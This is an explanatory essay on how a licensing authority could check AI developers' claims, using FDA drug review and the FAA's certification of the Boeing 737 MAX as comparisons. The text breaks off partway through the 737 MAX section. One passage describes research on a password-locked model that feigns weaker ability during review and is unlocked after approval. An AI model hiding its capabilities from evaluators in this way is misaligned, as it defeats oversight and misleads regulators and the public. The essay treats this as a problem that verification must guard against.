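# How licensing authorities can check AI developers' claims before certifying a system

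## What a licensing authority decides, and what developers claim

A licensing authority is a public body whose permission a company needs before it may carry out a specified activity, such as selling a drug or putting a new type of aircraft into service. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the licensing authority for medicines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is the one for aircraft designs. Since 2023, some politicians, academics and AI executives have proposed the same arrangement for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal, calls this approval regulation, under which a firm may not market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety.

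Most of what the authority knows about the product comes from the company that wants to sell it. The developer chose the training data, ran the training, designed most of the tests and decided which results to write up. Before it decides, the authority therefore has to find out whether the developer's statements are accurate and leave out nothing that matters (a truth check), and whether the system, the way it was made and its planned use comply with the law (a legality check). The authority needs both checks because a developer can pass one and fail the other.

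### From filing to decision

A hypothetical company, Alder, wants to release a frontier model, Alder-4, in a country that has adopted the procedure in *Certified Safe*. *Certified Safe* adapts the FAA's procedure for aircraft types.

Before any training, Alder submits its first filing, which describes the planned model, the timetable, Alder's forecast of how the model's abilities will grow, and the safety and security measures that Alder and the authority have agreed on. The authority verifies those measures and grants a training authorisation. While the model trains under monitoring, the authority writes a list of requirements that Alder-4 must meet before release, and Alder writes a plan for experiments to show that it meets each one. After training, Alder runs the experiments and files the results, and the authority's staff verify them and compare them with the list. If Alder-4 meets every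 requirement, the authority issues a deployment card with the conditions of release, plus instructions for the safety work that must continue afterwards.

The authority can approve an application, approve it with conditions, or refuse it. If it does not respond, the statute determines the result. Under a rule of deemed approval, the application is approved automatically once the authority misses its deadline, so an overloaded office may license systems whose applications nobody has read. Deadlines can be short. The American drug law of 1938 gave the FDA 60 days to turn down an unsafe drug. If the authority refuses, Alder can usually go to court, where a judge will ask whether the authority acted lawfully but will not normally decide afresh whether the model is safe.

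People use "licence" loosely, but licensing differs from notification, registration, certification and auditing in what happens if Alder files nothing. Under a licensing law, Alder can't legally release Alder-4. Under a notification law, Alder breaks the law by not reporting to the authority, but it doesn't need anyone's consent to release the system. Registration is similar, except that the details go onto a standing list, whose keeper normally accepts any complete entry. A certificate is a formal finding that a system or developer meets stated requirements. If another rule makes the certificate a condition of sale, Alder can't legally sell without one; otherwise it can, though it may lose some cautious customers. An audit is an examination, which Alder can prevent by doing nothing if the auditors need an invitation, but not if they have a legal right of entry.

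A public register can be long and still contain little of what its readers would most want to know. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of all 409 systems on the Canadian government's public register of its own AI, found that entries covered tools, developers, technical capabilities and efficiency, but included much less about where officials use discretion, what infrastructure the systems rely on, or how uncertain their results are. Nobody had to be satisfied on those points before an entry was published. A licensing authority's main advantage is that it can refuse to proceed until it is satisfied.

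### What the application claims

The claims in Alder's application fall into six kinds. (The "weights" are the numbers that make up a trained model; whoever copies them has the model.)

| Claim | Truth check | Legality check |
|---|---|---|
| Which model this is | Will customers get the same model that the authority tests, with the same instructions and tools? | Does this type of licence cover a model of this size and kind? |
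| How Alder trained it, and on what data | Do the computing logs and data inventories match Alder's account? | Did Alder have the right to collect the data and train on it? |
| Evaluation results | Did the tests produce these scores, and did Alder run others that came out worse? | Do the scores fall within the limits the law sets? |
| Safeguards and security | Do the filters hold against a determined attacker, and do the stated controls protect the weights? | Do the measures meet the legal standard, and does the monitoring of users respect privacy law? |
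| The organisation's procedures | Do staff follow the written procedure when a deadline is close? | Does the procedure include everything the statute demands, such as incident reports? |
| Compliance with law | Are the facts behind the statement right? | Does the law, correctly read, permit what those facts describe? |

Every other claim depends on the claim about identity. Developers keep adjusting a model after testing it, and a few days of further training can change how it behaves. If the authority can't tie the test results to the exact version that customers will use, it can't assume the results apply to that version.

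Unlike the other claims, "Alder-4 complies with all applicable law" cannot be confirmed by measurement. The authority has to separate it into facts it can check and a legal rule it has to interpret.

A true claim can be grounds for refusing certification. Suppose Alder plans to sell Alder-4 to American banks for scoring loan applicants, and its application states that the scores predict defaults better when the model takes account of marital status and receipt of public assistance. Suppose the authority also repeats the analysis and gets the same result. The legal scholars Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) point out in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars credit-scoring systems from using either characteristic, so Alder's accurate claim gives the authority grounds to refuse. A company that expects a strict legality check therefore has a reason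 to describe its system vaguely, which makes the truth check harder for the authority.

Omission is the opposite problem, and the classic case comes from medicine. In 1937 the American drug company S.E. Massengill produced a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for strep throat. *Certified Safe* recounts how the company's control laboratory cleared the product after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance. Nobody tested whether it was poisonous. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The law did not then require Massengill to prove the drug safe, but if the company had needed to file an application, it could have truthfully stated that the drug had passed every test its laboratory ran.

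Suppose Alder correctly reports that Alder-4 refused to help with 95 of 100 questions about making biological weapons. It does not mention that its testers asked each question once, in English, with all the filters switched on, or that the model did much worse in an earlier round with the filters off. An authority that checks only whether the number is right would miss these omissions. It also has to ask which tests Alder ran, which it dropped, and which it never considered.

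Test results can also mislead when there is nothing to compare them with. In a widely reported 2023 exercise, chatbots gave students without scientific training a set of pointers towards causing a pandemic within an hour. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) reports that browsing Wikipedia produced substantially similar pointers. Those chatbots are long out of date, so the comparison is weak evidence about the danger of present models. But a claim that a model is dangerous, or harmless, is still hard to assess until somebody states what a person could have done without it.

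### Four ways of checking, and two ways of being wrong

An authority can read the developer's documents, inspect its premises and records, repeat its tests, or run new tests of its own.

Reading a developer's account takes the fewest resources of any check. It catches gaps and contradictions, but not a false account that is consistent with itself. Guha and colleagues argue that disclosure works only if an agency has the expertise to identify and verify the relevant information, and that some of the information a disclosure rule demands may be impossible to collect.

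In an inspection, the authority looks beyond the developer's documents, examining raw logs and internal messages and talking to the people who did the work. This is how it would find the test round that Alder left out. Inspection is also probably the best way to check claims about training data and procedures, because a finished model gives only patchy evidence of its training data and none of whether staff followed procedures. However, inspectors can see only the records that survive.

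When the authority repeats the developer's tests, it learns whether the developer reported them honestly and whether the results are stable. But the repeated tests have any design flaws the originals had. Other laboratories would have got the same result from Massengill's fragrance test, which could not show that the drug was poisonous.

Only a new test can reveal a danger that the developer never looked for. The American Medical Association's laboratory was the first to test the elixir for toxicity, and it found the poison. For AI, new testing is also the hardest way to check a claim. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, describes the science of AI evaluation as in its infancy, with leading developers still discovering new capabilities and safety problems after release, and notes that machine learning expertise is mostly in industry and universities, with little in the federal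 government. Methods have advanced since then, but a test that fails to bring out a capability still does not prove that the capability is absent. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define auditability as the capacity of an AI system to undergo independent assessment against ethical, legal and technical standards throughout its life. The obstacles they list are opaque systems, inconsistent documentation, and a lack of standard tools and metrics for auditors. An authority can improve documentation by refusing incomplete files, but it can't create a standard metric just by requiring one.

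However it checks, an authority can make two errors. It can approve a system that is unsafe, or refuse one that is safe.

Reversing the approval of an unsafe product can take a lot of work, even when it is possible. The FDA sent out nearly all of its inspectors and chemists to retrieve the elixir, and they recovered the 234 gallons that remained. A developer that serves a model from its own computers can switch it off, but a developer that has published the weights cannot recall them, because anyone may have downloaded or modified them.

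The harm from refusing a safe system is harder to see, because most of the people who would have benefited never find out. Stanford HAI's *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), a policy brief, warns that licensing could burden developers with few resources the most, impede useful safety research and leave the market to a few rich companies. If that happened, wrongful refusals and long delays would themselves make AI less safe.

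Let *p* be the authority's estimate of the chance that Alder-4 is unsafe, *H* the harm of releasing it if it is unsafe, and *B* the benefit of releasing it if it is safe. Approval makes sense when *pH* is smaller than (1 − *p*)*B*, or equivalently when *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *H*). If the harm would be 99 times as large as the benefit, the authority should approve only when it puts the chance of danger below one in a hundred. Nobody has good numbers for *H* or *B* for a frontier model, so the formula can't settle the decision, but it helps show why checking matters. Better evidence can reduce both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals, while a stricter standard applied to the same evidence reduces the first only by increasing the second.

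### Unlawfulness by default

Malgieri and Pasquale (2022) argue in *From Transparency to Justification* that if the authority is still unsure after its checks, it should decide against the developer. They observe that policymakers tend to presume a firm's AI is legal and investigate only when they suspect wrongdoing. Malgieri and Pasquale would reverse this presumption for high-risk systems, which they call "unlawfulness by default".

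Under this procedure, the developer assesses the risk of its own system, then certifies the system itself and, if the assessment shows high risk, asks a strict regulator for approval. Malgieri and Pasquale require the developer to justify the system by showing that it is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. A justification in their sense consists of a norm and proof that the system conforms to it, whereas an explanation only describes how the system works. They take most of their norms from the principles in Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law. The developer must show, among other things, that it processes data on a lawful basis, that it uses only data collected for this purpose and no more than the purpose needs, and that the system treats people fairly. "Legality" here includes fairness, necessity and accountability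 as well as compliance with particular rules. This is much broader than the legality check most authorities carry out, and it leaves more to the official's judgement.

Malgieri and Pasquale's best argument for licensing is that once people rely on a product, a regulator can do harm either by acting against it or by holding back. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned the companion chatbot Replika, and then ChatGPT, after many people had come to rely on them, and some users suffered distress. Checking before release avoids this dilemma at the start, but it would return whenever an authority had to revoke a popular product's licence. Malgieri and Pasquale accept that licensing has to work alongside later enforcement, since a company can promise to meet a standard and then abandon it.

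The scheme has considerable drawbacks, most of which Malgieri and Pasquale concede. The standard may seem unworkable while companies of every size use AI, so they would begin with the largest firms' most troubling practices, such as systems that affect more than a million people. They want lighter duties for small firms but no exemptions, because a small start-up can build a dangerous product. Licence fees could help pay for the regulator, as drug companies' fees do for the FDA. In the United States, developers may argue that requiring a licence to process information restricts free speech. Malgieri and Pasquale expect courts to apply only an intermediate standard of review, as an Illinois court did in a 2021 case about the facial recognition company Clearview AI. They leave estimating the running costs of the scheme's first version to later work.

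Two further problems affect checking more directly. First, the developer's own risk assessment determines whether the regulator reviews the system at all, so the most important claim is one that nobody outside the developer has tested. Second, the scheme fits systems with a known use better than it fits frontier models. Malgieri and Pasquale give the example of software that detects possible Parkinson's disease from the way people move a computer mouse. They would license it to a health provider offering early diagnosis and refuse it to a firm that meant to discriminate. Alder-4 could be used for either purpose, and for thousands of others that Alder has never considered. It is hard to define a standard without knowing the application, which Guha and colleagues identify as the technical obstacle to licensing AI in general.

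Placing the burden of proof on the applicant is still useful, because a missing record then counts against the applicant and the authority can refuse the application without proving danger. But it doesn't help the authority determine whether a complete and well-written file is true.

### The proposals of 2023

Licensing for frontier models entered American politics in May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged senators at a hearing to regulate AI. Some researchers argued that year that companies should need a licence to develop a model as well as to deploy it, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies use new models internally long before they sell them. The researchers wanted licences only for the riskiest activities, and worried that premature rules would lock in methods that were still at an early stage.

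In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, which Senator Blumenthal's office published. The framework would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Licences would be conditional on companies maintaining programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting adverse incidents. The body could audit companies seeking licences, and its staff would be subject to strict conflict-of-interest rules. The text uses both "register" and "license" without settling which it means. It never states that an unlicensed company may not release its model, so it is unclear what would happen if Alder filed nothing.

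Smith, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, added some detail a few months later. He described separate licences for the data centre, the training and the deployment. Microsoft, for example, might need one licence to host a model's training, and OpenAI two more to train and release it. He would also make development and deployment licences depend on the "verified execution" of rigorous evaluations. Verification was the least developed part of the 2023 proposals. Stanford HAI estimated that it would take months, if not years, to establish a dedicated agency with eligibility criteria and standards for testing before sale. Later American bills, including those of 2026, again addressed who would do the checking.

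## Drug approval: how the US Food and Drug Administration checks submitted data

The FDA relies on trials run by the company that hopes to sell the drug. This company, called the sponsor, designs the trials, pays for them and recruits the doctors who carry them out. The FDA therefore has the same problem as an authority reading Alder's application, and has worked on that problem since 1938. Its staff check the sponsor's work at several points, starting before a trial has produced any data.

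### From the trial plan to the pharmacy

Before a sponsor tries a new drug on people, it sends the FDA a protocol (the detailed plan of the trial) and the qualifications of the people who will run it. The sponsor may start the trial 30 days after the FDA receives these documents unless the agency puts it on hold, according to *The Food and Drug Administration's Oversight of Clinical Trials* (2007), a study by the Office of Inspector General at the FDA's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS). A sponsor can therefore test a drug without the FDA's express approval, but since 1962 it has needed that approval to sell one.

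The protocol commits the sponsor to an endpoint, the outcome that will decide whether the trial succeeded, such as the number of deaths within a year. Without that commitment, a sponsor could measure many outcomes and report whichever came out best. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on any one outcome, and the sponsor measures 20 unrelated outcomes, the drug will appear to work on at least one about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). For an important trial, the sponsor can also request a special protocol assessment, which asks the FDA to agree in writing that the design could support approval.

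After a drug has gone through trials, usually in three phases, the sponsor submits the results to the FDA, which expects data on each patient as well as the averages. FDA statisticians can then redo the sponsor's calculations and see how the results change if they account for missing patients differently or leave out a particular hospital.

In *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration*, the journalist Charles Seife (2015) describes a large trial of apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, in which a site in China had apparently altered patient records. The drug's reduction in deaths was statistically significant only if that site's patients were included, so the FDA had to consider whether the manufacturer could claim that the drug saved lives. Nobody could have worked out from the trial's overall averages that the result depended on one site.

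The FDA's statisticians could test the effect of removing the site, but somebody first had to discover that its records were suspect. This is the job of the Bioresearch Monitoring programme, which the FDA set up in 1977. Its inspectors spend several days at a trial site, checking that doctors followed the protocol and patients gave informed consent. They may also compare a doctor's notes in the hospital records with the data the sponsor received. A hospital keeps those notes to treat its patients, so anyone who invents a trial result has to falsify the notes as well or risk a mismatch. The programme also covers laboratories, such as those that test drugs on animals.

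Inspectors grade each inspection, and the most serious grade is "official action indicated". Seife reports that the FDA typically ignores data from a site with this grade when it judges a drug. Sometimes the FDA deems an entire study unreliable, as it did with one trial of the anticoagulant rivaroxaban. Eight of the 16 inspections in that trial received the worst grade, for problems that included falsification and discarded medical records.

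For a difficult or novel drug, the FDA may also convene an advisory committee of outside experts, who question the sponsor and FDA staff in public and usually vote. They can spot a weak argument, but they offer little defence against fabrication because they work from the same data as everybody else. The FDA doesn't have to follow their advice. In 2021 it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after its committee had voted against it.

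According to *Certified Safe*, the FDA's reviewers have six to ten months to reach a decision, and inspectors can investigate the sponsor's claims during that time. If the FDA rejects the drug, it tells the sponsor what is missing. If it approves the drug, the sponsor must still report serious side effects, and the FDA can require more studies or withdraw the approval. These later checks matter because a trial with a few thousand patients will often miss a side effect that harms one person in 50,000.

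### How much the inspectors see

The inspector general's staff estimated that the FDA inspected about 1% of clinical trial sites between fiscal years 2000 and 2005. They relied on a National Institutes of Health registry because the FDA had no complete list of trials. The FDA carried out 2,856 on-site inspections in that period, while Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Hit for Poor Clinical Trial Oversight* puts the total number of sites at about 350,000. About 200 FDA investigators had special training for this work, and most also did other kinds of inspection.

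The inspections also came late. Three quarters were surveillance inspections, which generally cover finished trials. Inspectors usually verify the data behind an application two or three years after the trials end. The FDA can still keep false data out of its decision at that point, but it is too late to protect the patients who took part. The FDA replied that it regards its review of the protocol as the most important step in protecting patients.

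Later figures are similar. In a further study, reported by Psychiatric News, the inspector general found that the FDA inspected 1.9% of domestic trial sites and 0.7% of foreign ones in fiscal 2008, even though more than three quarters of the patients were overseas. According to Seife, the programme carried out 644 inspections of trial sites in fiscal 2013 and gave about 2% of them the worst grade. All of these figures are more than a decade old, so they are poor evidence of how many sites the FDA inspects today.

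How much can such a small sample reveal? Start with a single site. Suppose a clinic has 200 patient records, 10 of which are false, and an inspector checks 20 at random. The chance that all 20 are genuine is

(190/200) × (189/199) × … × (171/181) ≈ 0.34

so the inspector will pick at least one false record about 66% of the time. To raise this to 95%, the inspector would have to check 51 records. And picking a false record isn't the same as recognising it. If the inspector recognises only half of the false records that come up, the chance of finding any drops from 66% to about 40%.

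Random checks are better at finding widespread fraud than at finding one crucial lie. If only one of 200 records is false, an inspector who checks 20 at random has a 10% chance of picking it, even if that record conceals the only death in the trial.

The odds of catching fraud are worse across a whole trial. Suppose a trial has 100 sites, five of which invent data, and the FDA visits two at random. It has about a 10% chance of visiting at least one of the five. An agency can improve these odds by choosing the sites with the most patients or the oddest results, which is another reason to collect data on each patient. Inspections may also deter some fraud, since any clinic could be inspected. But the FDA inspects too few sites for its approval of a drug to mean that somebody has checked most of the underlying records.

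Even when inspectors find serious problems, the consequences can be mild. CenterWatch, a trade publication, reported that between 2000 and 2005 the FDA found serious problems at trial sites 348 times, but disqualified investigators only 26 times and their data twice. These figures may still be consistent with Seife's statement that the FDA typically excludes data from the worst sites, because reviewers can leave a site out of their analysis without formally disqualifying its data.

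People outside the FDA may never hear about the problems its inspectors find. Seife searched for inspections between 1998 and 2013 that had received the worst grade and tried to match them with published trials. Most of the documents were so heavily redacted that he couldn't tell which trial they concerned, but he linked specific violations to 57 published trials. In 22 of these, the FDA had cited researchers for falsification or for submitting false information. The 57 trials had produced 78 journal articles. Only three mentioned the problems, and Seife found no later corrections or retractions that acknowledged them. For 59 of the articles, the inspection had ended at least six months before publication, so the researchers usually had time to add a warning.

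Seife could identify only those 57 trials, and they may not be typical. Still, doctors choose treatments based partly on journal articles, and a doctor who read about the rivaroxaban trial would not have learned that the FDA had rejected the trial. If an AI authority kept its findings confidential, a developer's customers would likewise go on reading the original claims without learning what the authority had found.

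### When an applicant has lied

Some makers of generic drugs, which are copies of branded medicines, made illegal payments to FDA employees. When the agency investigated, it found wider patterns of fraud in these companies' applications. It concluded that throwing out the false figures and judging an application on what remained was not enough, and announced its response in *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991), now usually called the Application Integrity Policy.

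Under its Application Integrity Policy, the FDA can respond to a company's misconduct by stopping the scientific review of its applications until the agency has established whether their data are valid. It may examine applications that the misconduct calls into question, as well as those it directly affected. The company has to audit its own work, and the FDA reviews the audit. The FDA can refuse applications that contain fraudulent data or withdraw approvals it has already given, and it publishes the names of companies subject to the policy in its *Application Integrity Policy List*.

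The FDA doesn't need to prove intent to deceive. Its definition of a "wrongful act" includes bribery and untrue statements of material fact, but also unreliable data resulting from a pattern of errors, whether from incompetence, negligence or inadequate procedures. This is sensible because patients are no safer if the errors were honest. It also means the agency doesn't have to establish what a company's managers knew, which can take years.

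The policy resembles Malgieri and Pasquale's "unlawfulness by default", except that the FDA starts by trusting the applicant and shifts the burden of proof to it only after discovering a problem. A company with many products risks losing much more than one application. However, the policy is useless until somebody discovers the first false statement.

Ranbaxy, an Indian generic drug manufacturer, gave the FDA false dates for some of its stability tests. A generic manufacturer doesn't normally repeat the original drug's trials. It has to show that its copy delivers the same ingredient in the same way and remains stable in storage, so approval depends heavily on its own laboratory records. In a stability test, the manufacturer stores a drug and tests it at set intervals, often months apart. Ranbaxy ran some of these tests weeks or months after the dates it reported, and sometimes ran tests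 due at different intervals within a few days of each other.

The false dates exactly matched the schedule the FDA wanted to see, so a reviewer reading the file would have had little reason for suspicion. Dinesh Thakur, a former Ranbaxy executive, raised the alarm by reporting the company to the FDA in 2005, and he filed a whistleblower lawsuit in 2007. The FDA applied its integrity policy to Ranbaxy's factory at Paonta Sahib in 2009, and the company accepted a court-enforced settlement in 2012. *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling 'adulterated drugs'* (Eban, 2013) reported that Thakur's lawsuit remained sealed until the company pleaded guilty in May 2013, about eight years after his first report.

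Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felony charges. It admitted making and distributing adulterated drugs from two Indian factories, failing to file required reports, and making material false statements to the FDA, according to Skadden's *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013). A drug is legally "adulterated" if it was made without proper manufacturing controls, even if the tablets are fine. The company paid $150 million in criminal fines and forfeiture and $350 million to settle civil claims. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013) called it the largest drug safety settlement with a generic manufacturer up to that time.

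A company may also discover false data before the regulator does. In 2019 AveXis, a Novartis subsidiary, told the FDA that its application for a gene therapy contained manipulated test data. The FDA had already approved the therapy, and AveXis had known about the problem for months. BioPharm International's *Data Integrity Violations Draw Strong FDA Rebukes* reported that only a small part of the test data seemed to be affected and that Novartis had dismissed the scientists linked to the manipulation. An authority could reduce the risk of such delays by requiring applicants to report errors as soon as they find them and penalizing those who wait until after the decision.

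Fabricated data sometimes comes from a contractor rather than the applicant. In 2024 the FDA warned makers of medical devices that outside testing laboratories were supplying fabricated or otherwise unreliable results, and that September it published warning letters to two laboratories in China. *Device makers must verify third-party lab data, FDA warns*, a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells, notes that the FDA requires applicants to attest to the accuracy of everything they submit. A manufacturer is therefore responsible for results it bought from somebody else. If Alder hires a company to test Alder-4, the authority should ask for that company's raw results too.

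### Would these checks work for AI?

Much of the procedure transfers easily to AI. Alder and the authority can agree on tests and pass marks before Alder sees any results. Alder can hand over every transcript from its tests, the equivalent of data on each patient, and the authority can regrade the answers. Halting all of a company's applications after a false statement would work as well for AI as it does for drugs, though a frontier developer may have only one or two applications to halt.

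Inspecting records is likely to be less reliable for AI than for drugs, because a hospital keeps its notes independently of the sponsor, whereas the logs of Alder's tests come from Alder's own computers. But the authority can rerun the tests, which the FDA usually can't do because repeating a drug trial would mean recruiting thousands of patients and waiting years. Many AI tests are automated and may finish within hours.

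*Certified Safe* proposes giving the authority full access to the trained model, so that staff could repeat any test the developer can run. They would repeat a sample of Alder's experiments without telling Alder which ones, and gradually build a private collection of their own tests. The sampling arithmetic is the same as for patient records, except that the authority could often repeat all the automated tests. *Certified Safe* still treats the danger from fraudulent results as uncertain, because AI experiments are less well understood than drug trials or test flights.

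Repeating a test only helps if the authority has the right model. *Certified Safe* cites research in which a model imitates a weaker one until somebody enters a password. Alder could submit such a model and enter the password after approval. Volkswagen similarly fitted 11 million diesel vehicles with devices that reduced emissions in the laboratory but not in normal driving. To prevent model substitution, *Certified Safe* suggests ways to verify training data and computing power, so that the authority can connect the model it tests to the training it monitored. But it classes the problem as a "deep" challenge, one that needs significant further work before licensing can succeed.

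Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell challenge the comparison with drugs most directly in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). *Certified Safe* attributes two objections to them: a complete list of requirements is difficult to write for a technology with novel risks, and the authority may be unable to trust the data that developers submit. Private tests and secret repetition are a reasonable answer to the second objection. The first is harder to answer and is part of the more general problem of defining exactly what the authority would be approving.

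A drug application covers a particular substance, at a stated dose, for a stated condition. *Certified Safe* proposes that the equivalent product in AI should be the model itself, not the applications people build on it. This gives the authority something definite to test, but other software can make a model more capable without altering it. For example, a simple program might ask Alder-4 the same question many times and keep only the best answer. *Certified Safe* would therefore have testers use the best methods available for drawing out a model's abilities, and test again after release as those methods improve. The authority would have to reconsider its approval when people learn to do more with the model.

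AI certification also lacks an endpoint like the deaths or strokes counted in drug trials, because nobody can count the catastrophes that a model would cause if released. *Certified Safe* calls for each requirement to have a test that reliably passes models that meet it and fails those that don't. It doesn't offer a full list of requirements, and it warns that very specific ones can create an illusion of safety. To find gaps, it suggests working through how harm could occur, asking for public comments and commissioning studies of new risks. These are good ways to lengthen the list, but they can't show that it is complete, and *Certified Safe* classes this challenge as "deep" too.

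A low average failure rate, even one measured over many tests, is much less reassuring when people are trying to cause failures. If Alder-4 gives no dangerous answers to 3,000 randomly chosen questions, the authority can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 questions of that kind would produce one. But some users of AI will search for the question that gets past the filters, whereas patients don't search for the deadliest combination of pills.

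A drug company can't change its molecule after approval and keep the same licence, while AI developers change their models routinely. Under *Certified Safe*, if Alder adjusts the model during the review, it must repeat a large representative sample of the tests. After release, Alder would notify the authority of further safety training, and some tests might follow while customers kept using the model. This makes sense for an urgent repair, because a delay would leave people exposed to the fault. It seems too lenient for a routine upgrade, because customers would be using the new version before anyone had checked it. The authority could require the tests before a routine upgrade is released, which would be a much smaller burden than repeating a drug trial.

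Carpenter and Ezell call at least part of this dispute empirical, and *Certified Safe* agrees that better evaluations could settle some of it. But no evaluation of Alder-4 would reveal that Alder was secretly using another model internally. Employees might know, as they did at Ranbaxy and Volkswagen. At Volkswagen, one employee defied his supervisors and told regulators about the devices. *Certified Safe* therefore recommends legal protection for whistleblowers and suggests considering rewards. It cites the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, which awarded whistleblowers more than $500 million in 2021.

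## Aircraft certification: the Boeing 737 MAX and facts left out

The FAA approves a new aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. Like the FDA, the FAA relies on tests that the applicant runs. It also lets some of the applicant's employees decide, on the agency's behalf, whether the results satisfy the rules. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has called for an aviation-style agency for AI, so the ways this arrangement can fail are relevant to AI licensing.

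The best-documented failure is the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017. One of the aircraft crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two flights. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to raise it. Boeing employees had asked about both the sensor and the repeated activation of MCAS before the FAA certified the aircraft.

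### Who makes the findings

Certification begins with a negotiation over which regulations apply and which year's version of each. The manufacturer then writes certification plans, which set out how it will show that each part of the aircraft complies. If a design raises an unusual question, the FAA can open an "issue paper", which it must close before certifying the aircraft. The manufacturer carries out analyses, simulator sessions and test flights, and for each requirement somebody makes a formal finding that the aircraft complies. A separate part of the FAA, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, considers how airline pilots will fly the aircraft and what training they need. Boeing applied for the MAX's certificate in June 2012, and the process took almost five years.

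American law allows the FAA to delegate findings to qualified people outside the agency. At Boeing, these people are the company's own employees. After the crashes, the FAA asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, to examine how it had certified the MAX's flight controls. The team reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that about 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated organisation. The FAA office that supervised them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's aircraft programmes.

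With those numbers, the FAA could not have made all the findings itself. It also lacked some of the expertise, and the joint review found that it had very few specialists in how people interact with machines. Most aviation authorities delegate for similar reasons. The joint review did not object to delegation, provided the authority stays closely involved, but concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently.

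The FAA at first let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the certification plans. By November 2016, four months before certification, it had delegated 79 of the 91 plans, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

The delegated employees still depended on Boeing for their salaries and promotions, a more direct conflict of interest than when a manufacturer pays an outside certifier. In a 2016 internal survey that a whistleblower gave to the House committee, 39% of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

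### How MCAS changed

To save fuel, Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had. They would not fit in the old position under the wings, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up. This made the nose more likely to rise in some manoeuvres, and the pilot's controls didn't resist as smoothly as the rules required. Boeing's solution was MCAS, software that moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the oncoming air.

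The original MCAS worked only at high speed, in conditions that airline pilots rarely meet, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that a pilot would respond within about four seconds if MCAS activated by mistake. That figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault to expect. The joint review found no studies that supported it, and cited a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they were expecting the event. Boeing also had reason to doubt the figure, because one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator in November 2012 and had called the result "catastrophic".

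In early 2016, test pilots found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS operate at lower speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original limit.

The redesign made the four-second assumption more important. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so the original version would reach its limit and stop after about two seconds. The new version could move it 2.5 degrees, which took about nine seconds. A pilot who responded in four seconds would have to correct a movement of about 1.1 degrees, while one who took ten would have to correct the full 2.5. MCAS could then activate again, and it did so more than 20 times on the Indonesian flight.

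Boeing didn't update the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe MCAS's new low-speed role. The House committee also found that Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if one or more components failed. The aircraft had two of the relevant sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. In December 2015, a delegated employee asked whether a single faulty sensor could mislead it. In June 2016, another raised the possibility of faulty readings, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. The chief project engineer, who approved the redesign, later told investigators that he hadn't known MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. When the FAA reviewed the aircraft after the crashes, it listed the reliance on one sensor and the repeated activation as its first two safety issues.

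The FAA at first kept the right to approve the two main safety assessments that covered MCAS. It delegated one of these approvals to Boeing in December 2016. In January 2017 it rejected a draft of the other assessment because of errors, and in the same response let Boeing approve the corrected version. Keeping both approvals might not have been enough, because an internal FAA review later found that an independent reader could not have understood the whole system from the safety assessment. But according to the joint review, the FAA would probably have obtained a safer design if it had been involved in certifying MCAS.

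### How pilots came not to know

Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required simulator training for pilots who already flew the previous 737. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million on this contract alone.

In 2013, Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS and warned in the minutes that emphasising it as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". They decided to keep using the name MCAS inside the company but describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system. A delegated employee, who was supposed to represent the FAA's interests, agreed.

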